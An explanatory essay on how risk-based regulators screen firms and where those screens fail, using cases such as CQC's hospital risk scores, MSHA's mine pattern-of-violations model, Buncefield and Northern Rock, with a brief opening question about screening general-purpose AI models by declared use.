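# Triage failures in risk-based regulation and the screening of general-purpose AI

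## How risk-based regulation decides where to look

Risk-based regulation sets the strictness of rules, or the amount of inspection, according to an estimate of risk. A food inspectorate using this approach might visit a meat-packing plant with a poor record every six months and a village bakery every two years. The alternative, as an interviewee explained in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, is uniform regulation, such as an annual visit to every premises. Environmental, food, workplace-safety and financial regulators in many countries now use the risk-based approach. Britain adopted it with particular enthusiasm after a 2005 government review led by Philip Hampton recommended it for all regulators.

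The case for risk-based regulation begins with the fact that no agency can enforce every rule in every firm all the time (Black and Baldwin, 2010, *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*). Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, have written much of the research on the subject. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) reports that New Zealand had two mining inspectors when the Pike River coal mine exploded in 2010 and killed 29 people. The Dutch environmental regulator had more than 270 separate legislative tasks in the mid-2000s (Baldwin and Black, 2016, *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*). Officials with too few resources have always chosen where to look, and a risk-based framework puts the choice in writing. It also requires an agency to decide how much harm it will tolerate. For that reason, *Risk-based regulation* (Black,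 2010), a chapter on eleven regulators in four countries, argues that regulators who work this way have to take risks themselves.

### What regulators sort by

Triage, or screening, is a quick first sort that officials use to choose which firms, products or models to examine closely. The feature they sort by is the screening criterion, which is almost always a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. Four criteria are common.

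One way to decide where to look is to score each business using data. An agency typically rates the business's inherent dangers, adjusts for the quality of its management and its record of breaking rules, and puts the result into a band. Some agencies use high, medium and low, while the Financial Services Authority (FSA), formerly Britain's financial regulator, had fifteen categories. The weights are a matter of judgement. Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied the management part of the score by three because it wanted firms to improve their controls, while the Environment Agency in England and Wales gave management little weight, so the same plant could rank differently under the two systems.

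A size limit is cruder and applies the stricter regime only to firms above some threshold in assets, tonnage or headcount. Such a threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, and it works to the extent that harm grows with size. Under a declared-use criterion, the maker's stated purpose for a product determines which rules apply. Under the remaining criterion, a new product that resembles an approved one gets a shorter examination, on the assumption that the old one was safe and that the differences do not matter. Statutes often fix these boundaries in advance. English environmental law requires a specialist licence for some activities, a standard licence for others and only notification for the rest. Baldwin and Black observe that the resulting risk categories can follow the legal framework more closely than any scientific assessment.

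Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence have relied on use-context screening, as in the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. This means sorting AI systems by their declared purpose and setting, so that software for ranking job applicants gets close scrutiny and software for recommending films gets very little. The approach is sensible for a system that does one thing, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks, and companies build the same model into many different products. A model sold as an office assistant may also be able to find and exploit software flaws. This is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm, and the model may have it whatever use the seller declares. It is therefore unclear whether sorting by use can work for such models at all, or whether regulators should sort by model or by developer instead.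 Older fields of regulation have a long record of screens that worked badly, and the reasons are relevant to this question.

### Probability times impact

Most scoring systems descend from one formula, though Black and Baldwin note that many agencies follow it only loosely:

risk = probability × impact

Probability is the chance of a harmful event in some period, and impact is the size of the harm. For example, a fuel depot with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost £1 billion has a score, probability times impact, of £500,000 a year. A chain of warehouses where workers slip and fall 100 times a year, at a cost of £10,000 each time, scores £1 million, so the regulator inspects the warehouses first. The £1 billion figure is realistic. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England cost more than that, according to estimates in the Environment Agency's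 *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025).

The product of probability and impact correctly ranks the warehouses as costlier when averaged over a very long time, but it hides the difference in kind between the two dangers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the formula misleading because it equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, mild one, "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed to define risk as a set of triplets, {(*s*, *p*, *x*)}, which list what can happen in each scenario, how likely it is, and how much damage it does. From the full list an analyst can draw a curve giving the probability of damage greater than any chosen amount. The product, summed over the scenarios, is only the mean of that curve. Only the depot's curve has a tail reaching £1 billion. Kaplan and Garrick also added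 a line to the list, missing from a score that adds up known hazards, for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and the analyst must assign some probability to it.

Nobody knows the depot's probability of explosion accurately enough for the ranking, which is probably the worse difficulty in practice. If the true figure is 1 in 500, the score rises to £2 million and the order reverses. Twenty years without an explosion would have a 99% chance of occurring if the annual risk were 1 in 2,000 and a 96% chance if it were 1 in 500, so such a record would hardly help an inspector choose between the two. The warehouses, however, have a hundred accidents a year, which provide ample data for estimating their risk.

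The formula can also mislead when officials apply it one firm at a time. In *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012), Black and Baldwin describe thousands of farms that each release a little effluent into a watercourse. Each farm is a low risk, but the practice scored as a whole is a very large one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms, of which 20 are dangerous. Its screen flags 80% of the dangerous firms and 10% of the others.

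| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The 4 dangerous firms the screen misses are false negatives, and the 98 harmless firms it flags are false positives. Because dangerous firms are rare, about six in seven flagged firms are harmless, even though the screen correctly clears 90% of harmless firms. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of psychiatric assessments for violence: violent psychosis is so rare that even a much better test than any now in use would wrongly flag many more people than it correctly identified.

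The agency has staff to visit 60 firms, which it chooses at random from the 114 flagged. It can expect to find 60 × 16/114, or about 8, of the dangerous ones, compared with about one if it chose at random from all 1,000 firms. About 12 dangerous firms still go without a visit, including about 8 that the screen had flagged.

With a fixed number of inspectors, loosening the criterion can lead the agency to find fewer dangerous firms, even though the screening misses fewer of them. Suppose a looser setting catches 19 of the 20 dangerous firms but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The list grows to 313 firms, and the same 60 visits find fewer than 4 dangerous ones.

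The example so far has treated all 20 dangerous firms as equally harmful. Suppose instead that 19 of them could each do £1 million of damage, the other could do £100 million, and that firm is among the 4 the screen missed. The agency can still truthfully report that its screen catches 80% of dangerous firms, even though the 8 that inspectors find account for only about 7% of the possible harm.

This is plausible because agencies build their indicators from past trouble, and a firm that is dangerous in a new way may look fine on all of them. Black and Baldwin describe "model myopia", in which officials become committed to a historical set of indicators and following the framework is the safest course for their careers. Hampton's remedy was to keep a small amount of random inspection. In the example, 6 random visits among the 886 unflagged firms would have less than a 1% chance of reaching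 the dangerous one. Over many years such visits might show that the score has a blind spot, but Black and Baldwin add that inspectors would have to set aside the usual framework when they make them.

### Three ways to fail

A regulator can fail to address a danger because its screening criterion is wrong, because officials apply a sound criterion badly, or because nobody acts on a correct flag. These failures are easy to confuse after a disaster, but each needs a different fix.

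Before 2008, British bank supervisors used the wrong criterion. The prevailing view in financial economics was that they needed to watch only the stability of each bank. Systemic risk, the risk that one bank's failure spreads to others, arose from the links between banks, so scoring banks individually could not detect it. From mid-2006 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) also gave a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to firms that had good controls and dealt openly with the regulator. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) received it in 2006–07, and in 2008 the government rescued the bank with £46 billion. The FSA's own review later called the idea of a dividend flawed and potentially dangerous, because cooperation should have been a minimum requirement. RBS's history of fractious relations with the regulator complicates the case, since it makes the bank look an odd choice even on the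 FSA's own terms.

Poor application is harder to see from outside. Management quality is reasonable to score, but some regulators that rechecked their old assessments found that supervisors had routinely overrated firms' controls, by about 30%. Limited resources and fear of blame can also distort scores. In their 2012 article, Black and Baldwin note that "low risk" in practice means "low priority", and that an agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage. The ratings then reflect the agency's workload instead of determining it. Henry Rothstein, writing in *Risk&Regulation* (2006), distinguished risks to society from "institutional risks", which are threats to a regulator's own position, such as liability and loss of reputation. He warned that people easily confuse the two. A score meant to measure danger to the public can then end up measuring danger to the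 agency.

The US offshore drilling regulator recognized a serious risk but was blocked from acting on it, so a better risk score would have made no difference. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which both licensed the drilling and policed its safety, knew that new deepwater techniques carried serious environmental risks. No rule covered those techniques, and when the agency tried more than once to require operators to submit a full safety case, industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it. In 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people.

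### Black's five disasters

RBS and Deepwater Horizon are two of the five cases in Black's 2014 comparison. The others are Pike River, Buncefield, and New Zealand's "leaky buildings" of the 1990s and early 2000s, where poor construction cost homeowners NZ$11.3 billion by the highest estimate. She chose cases in which a regime had failed to control the risk it was meant to control and an independent body had then investigated at length. These cases provide rich evidence of how regulation fails but no evidence of how often, because she did not compare them with similar regimes that had no disaster, and the investigators all knew the outcome.

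The most important finding for screening is that present problems draw attention away from remote ones. The FSA's board spent its time on the mis-selling of financial products and on business left over from earlier regulators, and its minutes show very little discussion of whether banks could survive a shock. The board that investigated Buncefield warned that attention to everyday workplace safety, which is less demanding for an organisation, can undermine the control of major hazards. RBS and BP, the oil company at Macondo, also paid too little attention to rare, severe events.

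Baldwin and Black help to explain why. What inspectors can see and touch shapes their idea of risk, and agencies tend to collect the data that is easy to collect. Slips and trips steadily supply both visible hazards and easily collected data. A scoring system built on that data will carry the same bias, so replacing an inspector's hunch with a formula does not by itself remove it.

Buncefield adds a different problem, which arises when two agencies regulate the same site. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, regulated the depot jointly. Each ranked sites by risk, and Black, drawing on the investigation board's report, found that the depot was a lower priority for the HSE. This need not mean that either agency made a mistake, because a risk score measures the threat to an agency's own objectives, relative to the other sites on its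 list. But the HSE was slow to finish its assessment, which delayed the Environment Agency's efforts to have the operator deal with particular issues. The agencies had a written agreement to cooperate, but the investigators found "scant compliance" with it.

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a storage tank at the Buncefield depot overfilled. Petrol vapour spread beyond the site boundary and ignited, and the explosion and fires affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses, according to the HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*. Nobody died, in large part because it happened so early in the day. The planning and regulatory system had not considered how an explosion would affect people living nearby, because no agency's mandate included assessing that risk.

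It is unclear whether a higher ranking at the HSE would have prevented the disaster. The blast was far stronger than experts expected from a vapour cloud, and the investigators had not fully explained it by the time they finished. But they judged that the circumstances that led to the vapour's escape were predictable, and an earlier, closer inspection might have caught them.

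## Risk scores for English hospitals and American coal mines

An agency that inspects only sites with high risk scores learns little about the rest, so it rarely discovers how many dangerous sites it missed. English hospitals are an exception. National Health Service hospital trusts each run one or more hospitals in an area. Between 2013 and 2016 the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, gave every hospital trust a risk score and also inspected every trust, so researchers could compare the scores with the inspection results.

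CQC had good reasons to want a score. It had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 care providers at nearly 50,000 locations. It was also under pressure after a scandal at the Mid Staffordshire trust, where hundreds of patients died needlessly between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry concluded in 2013 that CQC had to monitor risk as close to real time as possible, according to *Detecting Failure*, King's College London's account of its own research on the subject. That year CQC introduced a system called Intelligent Monitoring, which the consultants McKinsey & Company had helped to design.

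### How the hospital score worked

CQC collected about 150 indicators for each trust, including death rates, waiting times, staff and patient surveys, reports from whistle-blowers and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. On each one a trust received 0 for "no evidence of risk", 1 for "risk" or 2 for "elevated risk", usually depending on how far it stood from the norm for all trusts or from a fixed target. As Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, explain, the risk score *R* was the trust's total as a percentage of the worst total it could have had:

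*R* = 100% × (sum of indicator scores) ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply)

Suppose all 150 indicators apply to a trust, and eight are marked "risk" and five "elevated risk". The trust's total is 18 out of a possible 300, so *R* is 6%. CQC sorted the scores into six bands. Band 1, the highest risk, started at 7%, and band 6, the lowest, covered everything under 2.5%. This trust would fall in band 2.

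The bands were close together. With 150 indicators, 7 points put a trust in the safest band and 21 in the riskiest. Seven indicators moving from 0 to 2 would make up that difference. All indicators had equal weight, so a low rate of flu vaccination among staff could add as much to the score as a high death rate.

The three-level marking also discarded information. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, describe a trust that is just below the "risk" threshold on every indicator and so appears to have no problems. A second trust does far better on all but one indicator, where it is just over the threshold, and gets a worse score.

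### The test against inspections

Griffiths and three colleagues at King's College London studied the 103 trust inspections that CQC had completed and published by late September 2015. They matched each inspection with the trust's last risk score before the inspectors arrived, on average 77 days earlier. Large teams of inspectors and clinicians had rated 2 of the trusts "Outstanding", 19 "Good", 69 "Requires improvement" and 13 "Inadequate".

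The score failed at the hardest task, predicting a trust's exact rating. Trusts rated "Good" had a higher, meaning riskier, median score than those rated "Requires improvement" (4.74% against 3.85%).

Separating the good trusts from the poor ones was an easier task. The researchers followed CQC's practice in counting bands 1 to 3 as high risk. They counted the two better ratings as good and the two worse ones as poor.

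| | Good at inspection | Poor at inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Total | 21 | 82 | 103 |

The score classified 39 poor trusts and 10 good ones correctly, or 49 of 103 (47.6%). Flagging every trust would have been correct for 82 of them, or about 80%. The score also didn't help in choosing which trusts to visit first, because the 50 it marked as high risk included 39 poor ones, and 50 drawn at random would have included about 40.

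Four in five trusts performed poorly, so a more useful test may be whether the score could identify the worst. Of the cut-offs that Griffiths and colleagues tried, the one that worked best treated only band 1 as high risk. Of the 27 trusts in that band, 6 turned out to be "Inadequate". The other 7 "Inadequate" trusts were false negatives among the 76 trusts in the lower-risk bands. Overall accuracy was 72.8%, but flagging no trusts would have achieved 87%, because 90 of the 103 were not "Inadequate".

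Flagging no trusts would find none of the 13, so the comparison mostly shows that accuracy is a bad way to judge a screen for something rare. A comparison with a random draw is fairer to the score. Twenty-seven trusts picked at random would have included three or four "Inadequate" ones, so band 1 did better than chance, but the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.08), even though this was the most favourable cut-off.

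Griffiths and colleagues concluded that CQC could not use the tool to set priorities. The evidence is strong that the tool failed to separate good trusts from poor ones, but thinner that it failed to find the very worst, because there were only 13 of them. A randomly chosen "Inadequate" trust had about a 62% chance of scoring higher than another randomly chosen trust, where 50% would be a coin toss. The margin of error ran from 45% to 78%, so the data are compatible with either a worthless score or a fairly useful one. In either case, CQC would have missed more than half of the worst trusts by visiting only band 1.

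### Why the misses came to light

The study was possible only because CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 regardless of risk. If CQC had inspected only the 50 high-risk trusts, it would have found 39 of them (78%) performing poorly, and its targeting would have looked very successful. It would not have known that 81% of the trusts it skipped were also performing poorly.

A little random inspection, as Hampton proposed, would have exposed this. Five visits to randomly chosen low-risk trusts would on average have found four performing poorly, enough to cast serious doubt on the score. But to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 7 "Inadequate" trusts outside band 1, CQC would have had to visit 26 of the 76, about a third.

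The inspectors should also not know which cases the screen has flagged. CQC's predecessor once compared trusts it had selected by risk with a random sample, and inspectors found more breaches of standards in the selected group. But as Fenney, Baylis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care*, the inspectors knew which trusts were in which group, so they may have looked harder where they expected trouble.

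The 103 inspections were also an imperfect sample. CQC gave some priority to high-risk trusts at the start, and it may have moved some inspections earlier or later because of information that was not in the score. Griffiths and colleagues could not tell which way this would bias the result.

### Could better weights have rescued the score?

CQC may have had useful indicators but added them up badly. Allen and his colleagues at the University of Manchester tested this using the first inspections of all 156 acute hospital trusts. Instead of using the total score, they weighted the individual indicators with a statistical model. Missing data left them with 57 indicators and 120 trusts. They fitted the model to the half of the trusts that CQC had inspected first, then used it to predict the ratings of the other half.

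The model got every rating right in the first half and 24% right in the second, one percentage point better than chance. It was overfitted, since a model with 57 weights to adjust and only about 60 trusts to fit can reproduce the ratings perfectly without having learned anything general. The study is not a strong test of whether the indicators contained any useful information, because a modest signal would be hard to find with so few trusts. It does show that CQC could not have derived working weights from the inspections it had done by the middle of the round.

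In *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (2019), Allen and the same colleagues fitted a similar model to a much larger sample, using 32 indicators for 5,988 general practices (family doctors' surgeries). The model predicted 79.7% of ratings correctly, but predicting "Good" for every practice would have been correct 80.5% of the time. The model did not identify any of the 172 "Inadequate" practices, and it predicted "Good" for 140 of them.

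The researchers describe these predictions as little more than chance, which is perhaps too harsh if the purpose is to decide which practices to visit first. The model predicted one of the two worse ratings for 232 practices, and 108 of them (47%) received one, compared with 15% of all practices. An inspector working from that list would have found poorly performing practices about three times as often as one choosing at random, but the list would have left out 792 of the 900 such practices. The researchers also fitted the model's weights afterwards to the same practices, so CQC did not have those weights when it was planning its visits.

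### Inspection ratings as the yardstick

All of these studies assume the inspectors' ratings are correct. If inspectors judge inconsistently, even a perfect risk score would fail to predict their ratings. Fenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of CQC inspectors agreed on ratings more reliably than individuals did. The hospital teams were large, which should make their ratings more consistent, but no one has shown that those ratings track avoidable deaths or injuries.

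Inspectors and indicators may also measure different things. In UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, Henry Rothstein, one of the King's College researchers, gives the example of a hospital that has world-class stroke care and poor maternity care but gets a single score. An inspector who walks through the maternity ward will see problems that don't show in the hospital's average.

The way CQC marked the indicators is probably part of the explanation too. Most indicators showed whether a trust was unusual compared with others, while inspectors judged whether its care was good enough. If most trusts fall short in similar ways, few will stand out. On safety, 94% of the indicator marks were "no evidence of risk", yet inspectors rated most trusts "Requires improvement" and none "Outstanding".

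### How the regulator responded

The King's College researchers showed their findings to a senior CQC director in June 2015. According to the university, CQC had not known until then that its scores failed to predict its own ratings. In May 2016 CQC announced that a new system, Insight, would replace Intelligent Monitoring. It later told members of Parliament that it had studied which indicators were most closely related to ratings and had built on the results. Insight would include data on individual hospitals and services as well as whole trusts. The university wrote its account to demonstrate the impact of its research, so it had an incentive to present CQC as having acted on the findings.

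CQC also planned to rely more on data just as evidence against its data was emerging. In December 2016 its chief executive, David Behan, told the House of Commons Health Committee's *Care Quality Commission accountability hearing* (2016) that CQC did not need to repeat its detailed inspections of every provider. It could be "much more proportionate, targeted and risk based", and staff numbers would fall from 3,300 to about 3,000. There is a reasonable case for this, since CQC now had a recent rating for each trust, which is probably a better guide than 150 indicators. But ratings go out of date, and ending universal inspection removed the easiest way to check a new score. As CQC prepared to introduce Insight, the health-sector magazine HSJ reported that fewer than a third of CQC's inspectors believed the data they received before an inspection could reliably identify risks to patients.

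In a December 2025 review that CQC had commissioned from the King's Fund, a health charity, Fenney and colleagues found no published evaluation of whether Insight can identify or predict risk. They add that, outside primary care, CQC's analysis has changed little since 2017 from the approach used in Intelligent Monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the university's account of a redesign. A score based on patients' comments on review sites and social media, used in Griffiths and Leaver's *Wisdom of patients* (2018), looks somewhat promising as an alternative. Fenney and colleagues report that hospitals with better scores tended to do better at inspection.

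Hospitals are the easiest care providers to score for risk because they produce the most data. Much less information is available on care homes and home-care agencies. Even so, CQC's priority artificial intelligence projects include a predictive risk score for adult social care, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Care Quality Commission* page.

### Ten criteria for American mines

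The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) used a screen to decide which mines should face its most severe form of enforcement, not where to send inspectors, since it inspects every mine regularly. The Mine Act of 1977 lets MSHA put a mine on notice for a "pattern of violations". After that, the agency can order miners out of any area affected by a "significant and substantial" violation, roughly one that could contribute to a serious accident, until the operator has fixed the violation.

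MSHA hardly used this power. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010) reports that the agency took almost 13 years to write the regulations. The 1990 regulations contained two restrictions that Congress had not asked for. MSHA would count only final citations, meaning those the operator could no longer contest, and it would first warn the operator of a "potential" pattern. For nearly 17 years after that, district offices used their own judgement and did not put a single mine on notice.

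After fatal accidents at three mines in early 2006, MSHA decided to replace this with a formula. Three officials, including the head of the agency, tried out combinations of criteria until they had a list of mines they thought MSHA could defend. The head of the agency wanted the formula to pick out the mines that district managers already regarded as problems, and to leave operators little room to complain that the selection was subjective. These aims are understandable, but they differ from finding the mines where people were most likely to die. The Inspector General found that the criteria "lacked a supportable rationale".

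A mine had to meet all ten criteria in the 2007 model. An underground mine needed at least 20 significant and substantial violations in two years, and a rate per inspection hour at least 25% above the national average for similar mines. Its citations in the second year had to be at least 70% of the number in the first, which excluded mines that were improving quickly. At least five final citations in the latest year had to be for breaking the same safety standard. Injuries had only a small role: they could raise one of the model's scores by up to 20% for frequency and up to 20% for severity.

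A mine had to meet every criterion to be listed, so each added criterion could only shorten the list. The requirement that citations be final shortened it most. When the Inspector General's staff ran a corrected version of the model on data from May 2010, they got 21 mines counting only final citations and 91 counting all citations. Operators could influence this criterion by contesting citations, which delayed when they became final. Commenters had warned MSHA about this incentive before it adopted the rule in 1990.

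### The missing citations at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine, owned by Massey Energy, had a long record of violations, and reporters and politicians asked why MSHA had not acted on it. Eight days later the Labor Department admitted that a computer error had kept the mine off the list.

The program checked the status of each fine to decide which citations were final. It failed to count citations for which the operator had neither paid nor contested the fine and MSHA had sent a first demand letter. Upper Big Branch had eight such citations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010). If the program had counted them, the mine would have met the criteria in the autumn 2009 screening, and MSHA would very likely have sent a warning letter.

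The Inspector General found further errors in the program, which could count citations that MSHA had withdrawn or had issued to a mine's previous owner. On the May 2010 data, it missed 5 of the 16 coal mines that met the criteria and included one that did not. MSHA had kept no copies of its older data, so nobody can reconstruct which mines the program should have listed in earlier rounds. The agency had used the program for almost three years, and it found the first error only because 29 deaths had led people to look up one particular mine.

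Solis said that the error "did not have an impact on this tragedy". After a warning letter, a mine had 90 days to cut its rate of significant and substantial violations by 30%, or to bring it below the average for similar mines. Upper Big Branch cut its violations by nearly 65% between October and December 2009 without receiving a letter, so it would have passed and would not have been under a pattern notice in April.

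This is a convincing account of the mine's legal status but an awkward defence of the system, because it means that a mine could easily pass MSHA's test of improvement a little over three months before an explosion killed 29 people in it. Either the improvement did not last or the number of violations was a poor guide to the danger of an explosion. The reply also leaves out what the extra attention might have achieved. Joseph Main, who had become head of MSHA in 2009, wrote in *MSHA's 10-day Response to OIG's Alert Memorandum* (2010) that this attention included meetings with the operator, a review of the operator's safety plan and, in some cases, weekly visits by supervisors. It is impossible to know whether any of this would have prevented the explosion.

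### A limit on the number of flags

That work took a lot of staff time, so MSHA limited the number of mines it would warn. In the round that began in early 2009, the official in charge of coal told district managers to select no more than one mine per field office and three per district. In the autumn round, which should have caught Upper Big Branch, the limit was two per field office. Ten coal mines that met all the criteria received no warning because of these limits.

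A limit for each office is worse than a national one. The only flagged mine in one office's area would get a warning, while a more dangerous mine elsewhere could be left out because its office had several flagged mines. At least eight of the ten omitted mines were in a single district in southern West Virginia, which had the highest concentration of coal mines in the country. One was Justice #1, another Massey Energy mine. The model flagged it in early 2009, but MSHA sent no letter, and the mine's rate of serious violations rose. Inspectors took 42 enforcement actions there during a special visit two weeks after the Upper Big Branch explosion.

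Main replied that inspectors had continued to visit the omitted mines. They had spent 485 inspection days at Justice #1 alone, and no one had died at any of the mines since. But he agreed that the limits were wrong and said he would rather have split the overloaded district in two.

The limits also accidentally created a comparison group. Of the 65 mines that received a warning and that MSHA then monitored, 61 (94%) met the improvement target at the next inspection. The Office of Inspector General applied the same target to eight of the ten omitted mines, and only three met it. This is some of the best evidence that the warnings changed how operators behaved, but it is still weak because there were only eight mines and district managers had chosen which ones to leave out. MSHA pointed out that eight of the ten omitted mines had reduced their violations somewhat. The improvement among the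 warned mines also faded a little, with 85% still meeting the target after three inspections.

A shortage of staff also delayed laboratory tests of mine dust. Mine operators spread powdered limestone to stop coal dust from exploding, and inspectors send samples to a laboratory to check that the operators have used enough. The laboratory normally took two or three days in spring and summer but could take two or three weeks in the colder months, when inspectors sent more samples because dry air made explosions more likely. An inspector took samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March 2010, and the laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after the explosion. Eight of the samples were dry enough to test, and one failed. MSHA's investigators concluded in 2011 that coal dust had fuelled the explosion.

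### What replaced the 2007 model

Over five rounds of screening, the model flagged mines 89 times, and MSHA sent 68 warning letters. District managers recommended nine mines for a full pattern notice. For six of them, the department's lawyers or an independent review commission changed some of the citations. Another had a new owner, who got more time, and an MSHA official decided not to act on the other two. The agency issued one notice, in 2008, and did not enforce it. So even a perfect list would have had little effect unless MSHA had also become more willing or able to act on it.

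Main told the Inspector General in July 2010 that MSHA had stopped using the model and would not use it again. He promised new screening policies before the next round later that year, including a case-by-case review of the mines that the screen picked out, and new regulations after that. MSHA issued the final rule in January 2013. The rule removed both restrictions from 1990, so the agency can now count citations that an operator is still contesting and issue a pattern notice without first sending a warning.

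## Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank

A profitable bank can fail within days if enough of its depositors and lenders want their money back at once, which makes banks harder to screen than hospitals or mines. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, collapsed this way in 2007, as did Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, in 2023. British supervisors based how closely they watched Northern Rock on how likely they thought it was to fail, while American supervisors sorted banks mainly by size. Both banks grew fast on funding that could be withdrawn quickly, and supervisors reduced their attention to both while the danger was building.

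### How the FSA rated banks

The FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, rated firms with a framework called ARROW. InsureReinsure, an insurance news site, describes it as a way of identifying risks to the FSA's objectives from firms or whole industry sectors. ARROW used a version of the probability × impact formula. Impact depended mostly on a firm's size, which the FSA could read from the firm's accounts. Supervisors judged probability by assessing the firm's business and controls. A panel then reviewed their conclusions and decided how long the firm could go before its next full review. Two banks of the same size had about the same impact, so the one that looked safer could wait longer for its next one.

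Northern Rock counted as a high-impact firm, so its treatment depended on how likely the FSA thought it was to get into trouble. Over the previous decade it had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. According to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it had paid for this growth by borrowing from other banks for short periods instead of attracting more savings from customers. Mortgages last for decades, so the bank had to keep replacing the short-term loans as they fell due.

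In February 2006 an FSA panel concluded that Northern Rock deserved the lightest regime available and lengthened the gap between its full reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The team supervising the bank had proposed two years. Pollock (2008) reported in *FSA's many failings* for BBC News that the FSA did not then require supervisors to prepare any "developed financial analysis" of a bank for such a review. The FSA's internal auditors later thought that such an analysis, which the panel lacked, might have revealed Northern Rock's plans for aggressive growth and its heavy reliance on financial markets.

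A three-year gap would have mattered less if supervisors had stayed in close touch with the bank. The FSA called this "close and continuous" supervision, which was supposed to include reassessing the bank's risks whenever new issues arose. After February 2006 the team held only one set of meetings with Northern Rock's managers, on 30 April 2007. The auditors found agendas for five of those meetings and a typed record of part of one. As the bank's business became riskier, the team did not enter the new risks in the FSA's database, where they might have prompted senior managers to ask questions. The CFO adds that nobody effectively pursued the risks the panel itself had identified.

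The low rating was therefore hard to correct. It justified less contact with the bank, so supervisors gathered little information that could have raised the rating.

The FSA was also short of staff. Its department for big banks had lost 20 people in four years, and several large takeovers were keeping senior supervisors busy. Hector Sants, the agency's chief executive, told MPs that only three of its more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on Northern Rock, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*. He called the three-year gap "inadequate".

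The next full review was due in early 2009. In August 2007, banks stopped lending to one another after losses on risky American mortgages, and Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers began queuing outside its branches on Friday 14 September, 18 months after the panel's decision. This was the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

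### Risks that banks share

Rating banks one at a time made Northern Rock's weakness harder to see, because its risk of losing funding depended on other banks. Supervisors could not learn from Northern Rock's own files how likely the whole market was to stop lending.

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of failing in any year. If they fail for unrelated reasons, such as fraud at one and bad property loans at another, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. Now suppose instead that all ten borrow in the same market, which freezes in one year out of 50, and that they all fail when it freezes. Each bank still has a 2% chance of failing, so its rating is unchanged, and the average is still one failure every five years. But the chance that all ten fail together has risen from practically zero to 2%, and a supervisor who only adds up the ten ratings cannot detect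 the change.

The FSA had a further reason not to worry about cash because it assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of it in a crisis, as Pollock notes. The FSA and the Bank of England could each leave part of the danger to the other, like the two agencies at the Buncefield depot. The auditors were concerned that other priorities had "squeezed out" basic work on risks such as liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. The Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England to create a post of head of financial stability, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. Its holder could look at the market as a whole.

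The FSA's method of rating banks individually only partly explains its failure. Northern Rock was unusually dependent on market funding, and anyone who compared its accounts with those of its rivals could have seen this. At the hearing an MP, Michael Fallon, suggested that the FSA had known about the problem for two years. The Treasury Committee put most of the blame on the bank's directors, whose business model it called "excessively reliant on wholesale funding", meaning money borrowed in financial markets. A careful review of Northern Rock alone would probably have shown that it was more fragile than other banks, but not how soon the market might freeze.

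### Watching big banks whatever their rating

On 26 March 2008, the FSA published a summary of its internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. The auditors criticised the supervisory team, its managers and the shortage of staff. They recommended a review of every high-impact firm each year and a check on its supervisors every six months. The FSA planned to hire 100 more people. It also decided to make high-impact firms a main focus of supervision "regardless of probability of failure".

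Jayanth Varma, an Indian finance professor, questioned this decision on the day it came out. In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, Varma (2008) argued that supervisors should consider impact and probability together. He wrote that ignoring probability makes no sense unless the regulator believes it cannot estimate probability reliably.

There was good reason to believe that. Britain had not had a run on a retail bank for more than a century, so the FSA had no recent failures of that kind to check its ratings against. Its estimate for Northern Rock had also been badly wrong, but that one estimate was made without a financial analysis and does not show that a better-informed panel would have failed too. A yearly review makes sense either way, because supervisors cannot estimate a bank's chance of failure without regular contact. Varma's point still applies to the time that remains after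 those reviews, which supervisors should spend mostly on the banks that look weakest.

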